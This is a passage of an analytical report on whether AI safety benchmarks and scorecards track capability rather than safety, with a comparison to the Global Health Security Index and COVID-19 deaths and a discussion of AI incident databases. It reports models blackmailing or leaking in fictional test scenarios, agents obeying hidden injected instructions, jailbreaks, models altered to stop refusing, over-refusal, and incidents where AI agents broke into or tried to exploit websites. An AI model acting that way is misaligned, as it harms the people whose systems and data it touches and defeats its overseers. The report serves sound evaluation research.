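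The strong negative correlation for WMDP results partly from how the score is defined. WMDP is a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as biology, chemistry and computer security, and testers reverse the score so that a model that knows less is rated safer. The exam measures a hazard worth knowing about, but it doesn't account for safeguards outside the model and provides little evidence of how the model would use what it knows.

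### How scoring changes the result

Two ways of scoring the same answers can give very different correlations with capability. Ren and colleagues show this with calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, about 70 of them are right.

Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, on which lower is better. In a simple case where a model always states the same confidence, the formula is:

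Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and always states 80% confidence, while model B is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. B is perfectly calibrated and A is not. But A's Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and B's is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, where lower is better and the first term is the calibration error. A scores much better because it is right more often, which makes its second term smaller.

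Among the chat models, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. A measure based only on the first term correlated at 0.20. The Brier score works well for comparing two calibration methods on one model, because accuracy then changes little, but it is misleading in scorecards, which compare different models.

### Safety tests for AI agents

Ren and colleagues studied models that answered questions in a chat. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it handles. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

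Wang and colleagues measured capability as the average of standardised results on MMLU and GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science. They compared capability with three outcomes that were not part of the four benchmarks, and later added newer models for two of those outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation with capability, original models | After adding newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Success at customer service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
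| Avoiding blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

More capable models tended to do better work but, in the original group, also to blackmail and leak more. The evidence for the second result is weak, because the 95% intervals for the correlations of −0.44 (−0.85 to +0.09) and −0.16 (−0.54 to +0.22) both include zero. Among the 19 added models alone, the correlation was +0.07. The evidence is stronger that capability related differently to the two outcomes in the original group. For the 20 models with both results, the two correlations differed by about 1.0, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48.

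R-Judge has a separate problem, which is that a model can do fairly well on it without telling safe records from unsafe ones. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" identifies all of them, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 301 ÷ 571, or 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues could assess, although all five could partly distinguish safe from unsafe records. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records as safe, the highest share of any model, but its F1 was 0.702, barely higher than the program's.

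The choice of score also determines whether R-Judge appears to measure ability. Its F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU results. The share of safe records that a model correctly cleared, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16. That measure is flawed too, because a program that always answers "safe" would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing both kinds of error.

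AgentHarm scores an agent on how much of a harmful task it completes, so an agent that attempts the task and fails can still score as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks. It also labelled 96% of R-Judge's safe records as unsafe. But weak models don't always score well on AgentHarm. Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse than Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA and completed far more of the harmful tasks.

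### What small samples can hide

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between correctly judging safe records to be safe on R-Judge and avoiding harmful tasks on AgentHarm. Among the seven models they began with, those better at the first task had seemed worse at the second, with a correlation of −0.64, which could have suggested that cautious models are cautious about everything. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, about a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

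With only eighteen models, a correlation would have to be about 0.62 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. After adjusting for capability by partial correlation, Wang and colleagues found no clear link between any of the safety scores and success at ordinary tasks, but they note that the study could easily have missed one. They also ran each model only once on each benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they treat the whole analysis as exploratory.

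The study also cannot show that capability causes safe or unsafe behaviour. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, and a model that scores well on them may not be equally good at planning and using tools. Models from one company also share data and training methods. Within companies, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking varied from +0.71 for five Anthropic models to −1.00 for four Mistral models. Groups this small can produce extreme correlations by chance, but the results do not support a general rule that more capable models are safer or less safe.

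AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test agreed most clearly, with a correlation of 0.72 after the same adjustment. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence of convergent validity. It suggests that the two benchmarks measure something real besides knowledge, though only for that one kind of harm.

### Do safety benchmarks agree with one another?

If safety benchmarks all measured one common ability, their scores would correlate strongly. Two tests that each correlate with ability at 0.8, and have nothing else in common, correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If one of the two penalised ability equally strongly, the correlation would be −0.64. Weak correlations would mean that at least some of the tests measure something else.

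In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They dropped eight whose rankings were unreliable or barely separated the models, then compared the rankings on the other 48.

Apart from summarisation, the ability tests mostly behaved like measures of one thing. For example, a reasoning test correlated with a knowledge test about as strongly as with another reasoning test. Tests of the same safety concept correlated less with each other than tests of the same kind of ability did, by 0.29 on average. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative.

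These results complicate the simple version of the safetywashing argument, because neither a single general ability nor a single quality called safety explains all of them. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability than with tests of other safety concepts, but the difference was small (0.04 on average, ignoring the sign of the correlations). More capable models generally did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal tests had a correlation of −0.42 with tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for turning down harmless requests.

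BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, can measure reasoning ability as well as bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias tests (95% interval, 0.07 to 0.23). Yet BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

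BBQ accuracy is an average over questions that the passage answers and questions, like the one about the gym, that it doesn't. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation with capability of 0.77 on the answerable questions and −0.37 on the others. BBQ includes the answerable questions mainly for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported results on them as a measure of safety.

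Knowledge can also lower a fairness score. In DecodingTrust's fairness test, which Desai and colleagues also examined, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender. It loses points if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger gaps, which could explain why models that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to do worse here.

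These findings held for both older and newer models when Desai and colleagues split the sample at October 2024. But they didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing benchmarks, so they can't say how much agreement would remain among equally able models. They also warn that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, since safety may have several separate parts, like the five signs that doctors combine in the Apgar score for newborns.

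### The effect of the judge

Part of the disagreement comes from how testers mark the answers. In Desai and colleagues' data, whether two benchmarks both used an AI model as the judge predicted their similarity better than whether they tested the same concept. Results for racial and gender bias on one benchmark agreed much more closely than results for gender bias on two benchmarks.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks that draw on AI companies' usage policies and marked the answers to each benchmark's questions by all five methods. ForbiddenQuestions' own method classed 97% of the answers to its questions as unsafe, but JailbreakBench's method classed only about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions method counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the JailbreakBench method counts only those that give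 specific harmful detail.

The marking method affected the results more than the choice of questions did, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding suggestive because they tested only 13 models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one mid-table model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks depending on the combination of questions and marking method.

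An automatic judge can label a reply unsafe when the model is merely incompetent. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on tasks such as multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter. The judge, Meta's Llama Guard, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. AgentHarm's scoring has the opposite flaw when it counts an agent's failure as safety.

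### Should safety benchmarks be unrelated to capability?

Ren and colleagues want researchers to report how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with capability, and encourage them to design benchmarks for which the correlation is low. Their main reason is that safety researchers can do more good by working on problems that would remain or get worse as models become more capable. Developers are improving capability anyway, so any safety problem that it solves will shrink without special attention. A low correlation also makes it harder for a company to present a larger model as a safer one.

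One objection is that safety and ability scores may correlate because newer models tend to be more capable and their developers may also have trained them more carefully for safety. Suppose a company releases three models in three years. Their ability scores are 50, 65 and 80, and because the company improves its refusal training each year, they refuse 60%, 75% and 90% of dangerous requests. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but the benchmark measures the effect of the refusal training, not general ability.

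The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include. Adding several highly capable models with no safety training would lower it, even if the benchmark's questions stayed the same. Developers can also change it. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. If the most capable models all refused this often, WMDP's negative correlation with capability could disappear or become positive. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers should recalculate the correlations as training methods change.

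A better test of this objection is to compare models that have similar ability but different safety training. Khan and Hadfield-Menell included three "abliterated" models, which other people had altered to stop them refusing requests. Such changes usually leave most of a model's general ability intact. Two of the three ranked among the four least safe models under every combination of questions and marking used in the ranking, so those benchmarks were evidently measuring more than ability.

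Ability can also matter less than a raw correlation suggests. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, higher MMLU scores correlated with fewer successful attacks (−0.47). After the researchers removed the average for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03. So a model wasn't noticeably easier to attack in a language it handled unusually badly. This doesn't settle whether more capable models are safer overall, because removing each model's average also removes the differences between models that a ranking is meant to show.

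Some benchmarks come close to what Ren and colleagues recommend. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models tend to do when they act as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and among the most prone to unsafe behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet also had a high rating but behaved much more safely.

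A different objection is that some kinds of safety require ability. A medical assistant has to identify which drugs are dangerous together. An agent has to interpret a document well enough to detect instructions hidden in it, and a model has to recognize a disguised request for a weapon in order to refuse it. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. A benchmark of accidental harm that didn't correlate with capability would be suspicious, because it might omit a real cause of safety.

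A bad safety test can also easily have a low correlation with capability. If testers assigned safety scores by tossing coins, the scores would be almost unrelated to capability, given enough models. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. The benchmark also needs other evidence, such as agreement with a different test of the same behaviour.

The right standard depends on the claim. A hospital choosing between two assistants needs to know which one makes fewer dangerous mistakes, regardless of whether safety research or a larger training run made it better. A developer that says its safety work succeeded has to show more improvement than greater capability alone would have produced. It could compare the same model with and without the new safety training, or compare models of similar capability. Neither comparison would show that overall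 risk had fallen, because greater capability also adds to the hazard.

### What happens when a scorecard averages benchmarks

As with national indicators and wealth, averaging several benchmarks that track capability produces a score that tracks it even more closely. Suppose a scorecard averages four standardised benchmarks. Each has a correlation of either 0.8 or −0.8 with capability, and they have nothing else in common:

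| Benchmarks in the average | Correlation of the average with capability |
|---|---|
| Four on which abler models do better | 0.94 |
| Three on which they do better, one on which they do worse | 0.80 |
| Two of each | 0 |

Scorecard makers could therefore make capable models look safe, or make capability look irrelevant, by choosing which benchmarks to include, and they might not notice they were doing so. A correlation of zero in the last row would also be misleading, because all four benchmarks are strongly correlated with capability, but the positive and negative correlations cancel out in the average.

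Averaging two benchmark scores can be reasonable when the benchmarks penalize opposite mistakes. A model that refuses everything would score 100 for refusing harmful requests and 0 for answering harmless ones, and a model that answers everything would score the reverse. Both average 50, while a model that handles 75% of each kind correctly averages 75, so the average is higher for the model with better judgement. But a buyer would still want to see the separate figures, since the two models that average 50 would fail in opposite ways.

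A scorecard also needs to state whether it rates a model or the whole service around it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both received perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) because the companies' filters blocked the test prompts before they reached the models. The filters are real safeguards for customers, but these scores don't measure how the models would behave if a prompt got past them. Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 0.89 came from the model's own answers, so listing all three scores in the same column mixes two different measurements.

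Adding benchmarks doesn't necessarily widen coverage. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed test for risks that researchers have already identified and defined, and only two were designed so that they could reveal unforeseen ones. They also found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass or fail rates, so averaging their scores can give an insult the same weight as usable instructions for a poison.

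Separate results for models of similar capability are more informative than an overall average. Wang and colleagues give the example of three models with similar capability scores. In the fictional scenarios, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of its decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. A company about to give an agent access to its email would have good reason to look into that difference, although it couldn't use these figures to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in its own offices.

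## Did the pandemic preparedness index predict deaths from COVID-19?

The Global Health Security Index, which rates how well prepared countries are for epidemics, predicted deaths from COVID-19 in some tests and not in others. In 2020, countries with higher scores tended to record more deaths per person. When researchers later estimated the deaths that governments had missed and adjusted for age, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths in some sets of estimates but not in all. The index is the best-studied capacity scorecard tested against a held-out outcome. Its makers published it in October 2019, so COVID-19 deaths could not have influenced the scores.

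### What the index measured

The index comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a non-profit organisation in Washington), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. *Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes how experts used 140 questions to assess 195 countries' structures and processes, and scored each country from 0 to 100. The questions cover six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding to them, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the wider risk environment, which includes political and economic conditions. A country could therefore earn points for training epidemiologists even if its government would not listen to them in a crisis.

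The average score was 40.2, and the makers concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The United States had serious weaknesses: it ranked 175th for access to health care and received a zero for public confidence in government. But the total is a weighted average, so strengths such as its 98.2 for detection outweighed them.

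### The early tests

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 members of the OECD, most of them rich. It ranked each country on its cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and share of cases that had recovered by 15 May 2020, then averaged the four ranks. The rank correlation between preparedness and performance was −0.41, so countries rated as better prepared tended to do worse. The United States came 32nd in performance and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand came first, although it was 35th in the index.

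Part of that result reflects record-keeping. In the data, New Zealand had a recovery rate of 124%, which is impossible, and Norway had one of 0.39%, which would mean almost nobody there recovered. Norway probably didn't report most recoveries. It ranked 35th of 36 on this measure, although 20 of the countries had more deaths per million.

Two worldwide studies found that countries with higher index scores tended to have more recorded COVID-19 deaths. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31 between the index and deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Baum and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 for deaths up to 19 October. But when Haider and colleagues included the share of people aged 65 and over in their model, the index no longer had a clear relation with deaths. Each additional percentage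 point of older people was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of the index and mortality. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found fewer, and three found no clear relation. One study is counted twice because its result reversed during the pandemic. This tally is weak evidence against the index, because studies that use the same recorded deaths share the same errors.

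### How excess deaths and age changed the result

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, changed both how deaths were counted and how countries were compared. They first replaced recorded COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, which are all deaths in 2020 and 2021 minus the number expected in normal times. Excess deaths include people who died of COVID-19 without being tested and people who died of other causes because hospitals were full.

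Better-prepared countries record a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75% of these deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. After they adjusted for income, a 10% higher score on the index was associated with death records that were 10.6% more complete. The index rewards countries for good surveillance, which also raises the recorded death toll.

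With excess deaths per person as the outcome, the correlation across 183 countries was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Ledesma and colleagues then adjusted for age, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people and countries with high scores tend to have more of them. They took the COVID-19 death rate for each age group in the United States and multiplied it by the number of people of that age in each country. Adding up the results gave the deaths to expect if the country had American death rates. They then calculated a comparative mortality ratio:

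comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at American rates

A ratio above 1 means a country did worse than the United States would have done with the same age mix. An example with two invented countries shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. In this example, the reference country lost 1 in 1,000 people under 65 and 12 in 1,000 people aged 65 or over.

| | Country A (less prepared) | Country B (better prepared) |
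|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| Aged 65 or over | 5% | 20% |
| Recorded COVID-19 deaths | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Excess deaths | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Expected deaths | 15,500 | 32,000 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 1.29 | 0.75 |

Country B did ten times as badly as country A by recorded deaths, 20% worse by excess deaths, and about 40% better by age-adjusted excess deaths. These results differ only in how the same deaths were counted and adjusted.

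In the real data, the correlation between the index and the comparative mortality ratio was −0.39. After adjusting for GDP per head, Ledesma and colleagues found that each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95% interval, 0.06 to 0.37 lower). The world average ratio was 1.79. They used the 2021 edition of the index, which its makers had revised during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

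The finding depends heavily on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they repeated the analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, the relation disappeared. For countries that scored below 40, the institute's estimates were generally two to three times as high as the World Health Organization's.

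Many of those countries have no reliable register of deaths, so all three groups filled the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too much on officially reported COVID-19 deaths. In Zambia, a study that tested people who had died found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. That is a good reason to distrust official figures, but it doesn't show that the institute's model is right for every country.

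Using modelled deaths as the outcome can also reintroduce circularity. If a model predicts deaths partly from national wealth or the quality of health care, its estimate for a poor country will partly reflect that country's lack of capacity, so the estimate isn't fully independent of the index. The 2024 study of death records used the same institute's estimates, so it doesn't independently confirm the 2023 result.

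Even with these doubts, the early correlations were clearly not reliable evidence that preparedness had failed. When some countries measure an outcome more completely than others, comparing them can hide a protective effect or make it look harmful. Data on AI incidents could have a similar bias if developers with more staff detect and disclose more of them.

### Preparedness or general capacity?

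Ledesma and colleagues found that the risk environment was the category most closely related to deaths, although it was the least specific to pandemics. It covers such things as effective government, infrastructure and social inequality. Its correlation with the comparative mortality ratio was −0.59, compared with −0.34 for response and −0.25 for detection. It was also the only category still associated with fewer deaths when they used the other two sets of estimates. The health system category had no clear relation with deaths after they adjusted for income.

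National wealth may predict deaths just as well as the index does. *The Global Health Security Index: Another Look* (2022) studied 20 European countries, chosen partly because they are close together and have populations of similar age. For excess deaths up to July 2021, the correlation was −0.69 with the index and −0.71 with GDP per head. The index's correlation with recorded deaths per person changed over time, from 0.52 in July 2020 to zero by the end of the year and −0.55 by July 2021. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia went from being among the five countries with the lowest death rates to being among the five with the highest a year later. Analysts who published in the summer of 2020 had partly measured where the virus arrived first.

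Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, using 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which avoids most of the modelling problem. Overall, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when the researchers examined advanced and emerging economies separately, the relation weakened and in most years was not statistically significant in either group. Advanced economies had higher average scores (57.9 against 47.4) and lower excess mortality, so much of the overall pattern came from the difference between the two groups. The researchers conclude that the index may work better as a marker of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

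Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real relation harder to detect, and the sample contains few poor countries. Jang and colleagues found some support for specific preparations. In 2021, countries with better early detection scores had fewer excess deaths, even after adjusting for the other five categories and economic development.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, reached a more negative conclusion from the Seattle institute's estimates for 177 countries. They separated the share of people who caught the virus from the share of infected people who died, and adjusted for age, income, altitude and other conditions. The index was not meaningfully related to either outcome. Higher trust was associated with fewer infections. If the relation is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the Danish level would have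 prevented about 40% of infections. They also adjusted the death rate among infected people for smoking, air pollution and body weight. Good public health policy can improve all three, so this adjustment may have removed some of the benefit of capacity from the results.

A later comparison of 49 island and 145 non-island jurisdictions may explain some of the disagreement. Among non-islands, the index correlated at −0.53 with age-adjusted excess deaths. After adjustment for GDP per head, a score five points higher was associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. Among islands, the correlation was only −0.17, which could easily be chance. Islands had slightly lower scores on average (35.0 against 38.9) but far fewer excess deaths, about 59 per 100,000 people against 155. Many islands had closed their borders, which is easier for a country surrounded by sea. *Impact of Covid-19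 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* sorts jurisdictions into three groups by their control measures and also reports lower average excess mortality for islands in all three.

The index gave little credit for this advantage, and one of its indicators counted against it. Countries earned points for not having recently restricted trade or travel because of disease. Among non-islands, those with more points on this indicator had more excess deaths. The indicator seems to have rewarded the wrong policy for this virus, though the index's makers had reasons to discourage needless border closures, which can damage economies and punish countries for reporting an outbreak.

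On balance, the evidence suggests that capacity gave some protection. It doesn't show which capacities did so, but it is strongest for effective government and early detection.

### Was the index meant to predict anything?

The index's makers responded to the early studies by arguing that it was a tool for finding gaps and could not forecast outcomes. A score records a country's capacities, which its government may fail to use. Ledesma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2021 edition, likewise describe the index as "an inventory of the resources and plans available within each nation". Baum and colleagues point out, for example, that the United States scored highly for training epidemiologists, but that political interference kept its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from applying their science.

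Critics can reply that readers will naturally expect a country at the top of a ranking to cope well. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, for example, assesses the index's accuracy by comparing its scores with the performance of 29 countries. The index's makers ranked countries, labelled the top group "most prepared", and defended rankings as a way to attract press coverage and put pressure on governments.

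The makers' defence is also hard to reconcile with Ledesma and colleagues' claim that their result confirms the expected relationship and shows that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths. Lower death tolls in high-scoring countries can count as evidence for the index only if higher ones would count as evidence against it.

Some public health researchers argue that prediction is a reasonable test of a preparedness measure but only one of several. It works well where cause and effect are stable. For example, hospitals that follow infection-control rules have fewer deaths after surgery. A pandemic response depends on leadership, public trust and timing, and the death toll on one date doesn't reflect all of its aims, such as limiting economic harm. The World Health Organization's own assessment tools have other purposes, including holding governments to their treaty obligations and directing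 aid to the weakest systems. For these purposes, a measure has to identify missing capacities that a good response requires, even if those capacities don't guarantee a good response. Governments can also hold one another accountable for building laboratories more easily than for choosing good leaders.

This defence is convincing for a checklist, but less so for a single ranked total. Saying that a good response requires a given capacity is still a claim about outcomes, and it needs evidence that countries without that capacity usually do worse. The result can also depend on the date of the test. Vietnam, ranked 50th in the index, kept its daily cases mostly in single digits until April 2021, which seemed to prove the index wrong. By September it had more than 13,000 cases a day.

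### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most important difference between AI developers and countries facing COVID-19 is that AI developers create the hazard that scorecards grade them on managing. The coronavirus reached nearly every country from abroad, and hiring epidemiologists didn't make it more contagious. Even if preparedness reduced COVID-19 deaths everywhere, it wouldn't follow that better-resourced AI developers are safer.

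A few of the index's indicators resemble the AI case more closely. They cover biosafety, biosecurity and the oversight of research that could produce dangerous pathogens, all of which matter most in countries with advanced laboratories. Deaths from COVID-19 are weak evidence of whether these indicators work, because most of the countries compared were dealing with a virus that had arrived from elsewhere. A test would need to compare laboratory accidents across countries and adjust for how much dangerous research each country does.

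COVID-19 also allowed a much cleaner comparison than AI is likely to. Every country faced versions of the same virus within about two years, and statisticians could compare deaths with those of earlier years. AI systems differ in what they can do and how many people use them, and most of the harms they cause have no equivalent of a death register. A COVID-19 death was also usually counted in the country whose preparedness was being tested, whereas a fraud carried out with an AI model may harm people in a country that had no part in building or regulating the model.

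The comparison works better for countries that mainly use AI built elsewhere. Making their regulators, hospitals and police more capable doesn't make the models more dangerous, so evidence that capacity helped against COVID-19 is more relevant to them. But wider use of AI also increases these countries' exposure to its risks, whereas better pandemic preparation didn't require more exposure to the virus.

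## Can recorded AI incidents serve as an independent check?

Recorded AI incidents can't yet serve as a reliable independent check on safety scorecards. Public databases list only the harms somebody noticed and reported, and the reported share probably differs widely between countries and companies. The databases also don't show how much people used the systems involved. A single well-documented incident can still disprove a claim that a certain failure never happens, but incident counts are a weak basis for ranking countries or companies.

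Counts from the OECD's incident monitor would not be an independent check on the AGILE Index or the Global Index for AI Safety, even if the counts were complete, because both indices already include them.

### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, covers real-world harms and near harms from AI systems. Anybody can submit a case, and editors accept or reject it under a set of rules. They keep extending these rules because, according to the database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, experts have never agreed on what counts as AI.

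The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models made by OpenAI then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An event is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

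- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD uses "hazard" in its own sense, for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the cases | Human editors, from submissions and their own research | Language models, from a daily feed of news |
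| What it includes | Harms and near harms | Harms (incidents) and possible future harms (hazards) |
| Latest figure | Highest incident number 1828, in mid-November 2026 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards, on 10 November 2026 |

The OECD's much larger total is easy to misread because it combines incidents with hazards. Six of the 16 newest entries in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on 10 November were hazards, including a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Norway's decision to limit new data centres, neither of which had harmed anyone yet.

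The total is also growing faster. The OECD listed about 14,652 incidents and hazards in early May 2026 and about 17,048 in mid-September, an increase of roughly 17 a day. From then until 10 November, the total rose by about 34 a day. AI may have caused more harm in the autumn, but newspapers may also have written more about AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. It has also been reclassifying older cases, which could change the total without any new harm.

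Counts by country are even less reliable. The AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the cluster arose because Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and then searched the local press, working backwards in time. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a particular company.

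Much of the AI Incident Database depends on Atherton. Its *About* page credits him with 902 new incidents, while the next named contributor has 93. If he had searched the Albanian press instead of Kosovo's, Albania rather than Kosovo might now appear to have an AI problem.

The OECD monitor records the country where an event occurred, which is often not the country where the developer is based. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department's website. The monitor lists the case under Australia, so an index that counts incidents by that label could lower Australia's score for the behaviour of an American company's agent.

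Assigning incidents to companies can be difficult too. In Incident 1828, AI agents tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI during a safety test by another firm. Epoch AI did not name the models or their developers because it had not independently verified which were involved. A count of incidents by developer would have to leave this one out.

People who agree that an incident happened may still disagree about how bad it was. Researchers at MIT use language models to rate the severity of cases in the AI Incident Database. In a pilot study reported in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research read reports of ten incidents and rated ten types of harm in each. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few to measure agreement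 precisely, but weighting a count of incidents by severity wouldn't make it objective.

The AI Incident Database also keeps updating its figures for earlier years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). An analyst who tests a scorecard against 2024 incidents could therefore get a different result after the editors add more cases from that year.

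### Under-reporting and missing denominators

A country that records its AI incidents well can look worse than one that has more of them. Suppose AI causes 100 harmful incidents in country A and 200 in country B. If journalists or officials record 60% of the incidents in A and 10% of those in B, a database will show 60 for A and 20 for B. A will appear to have three times as many incidents as B, although it had half as many.

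A count also needs a denominator, which is a measure of how much people used AI. It might be the number of users, deployments, tasks or hours. Suppose people in country A used AI for 10 million hours and people in country B for 5 million:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that occurred | 100 | 200 |
| Share recorded | 60% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 60 | 20 |
| Hours of AI use | 10 million | 5 million |
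| Recorded incidents per million hours | 6 | 4 |
| Actual harms per million hours | 10 | 40 |

Dividing recorded incidents by hours of use narrows the gap between A and B, but A still looks worse, even though an hour of AI use is four times as likely to cause harm in B. This division does not correct for under-reporting, so the analyst has to do that separately.

If analysts knew the share of incidents recorded, they could divide the recorded count by it to get the true total (60 ÷ 0.6 = 100, and 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200). They can sometimes estimate that share by comparing two databases, a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one database lists 60 incidents, a second lists 50, and 30 appear in both. The second database lists half of the incidents in the first. If it also lists half of all incidents, the total is 100.

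This method works only if being in one database doesn't make a case more likely to be in the other. The OECD monitor depends entirely on news reports, and the AI Incident Database depends heavily on them. A widely reported case will therefore probably be in both, and a case that no newspaper covers may be in neither. The databases would overlap more than the method assumes, so the estimated total would be too low.

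Aviation shows how a good denominator helps measure safety. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile in commercial air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A raw count of deaths would hide much of that improvement because air travel has grown. Aviation accidents are also clearly defined and investigated by experts, unlike most AI incidents.

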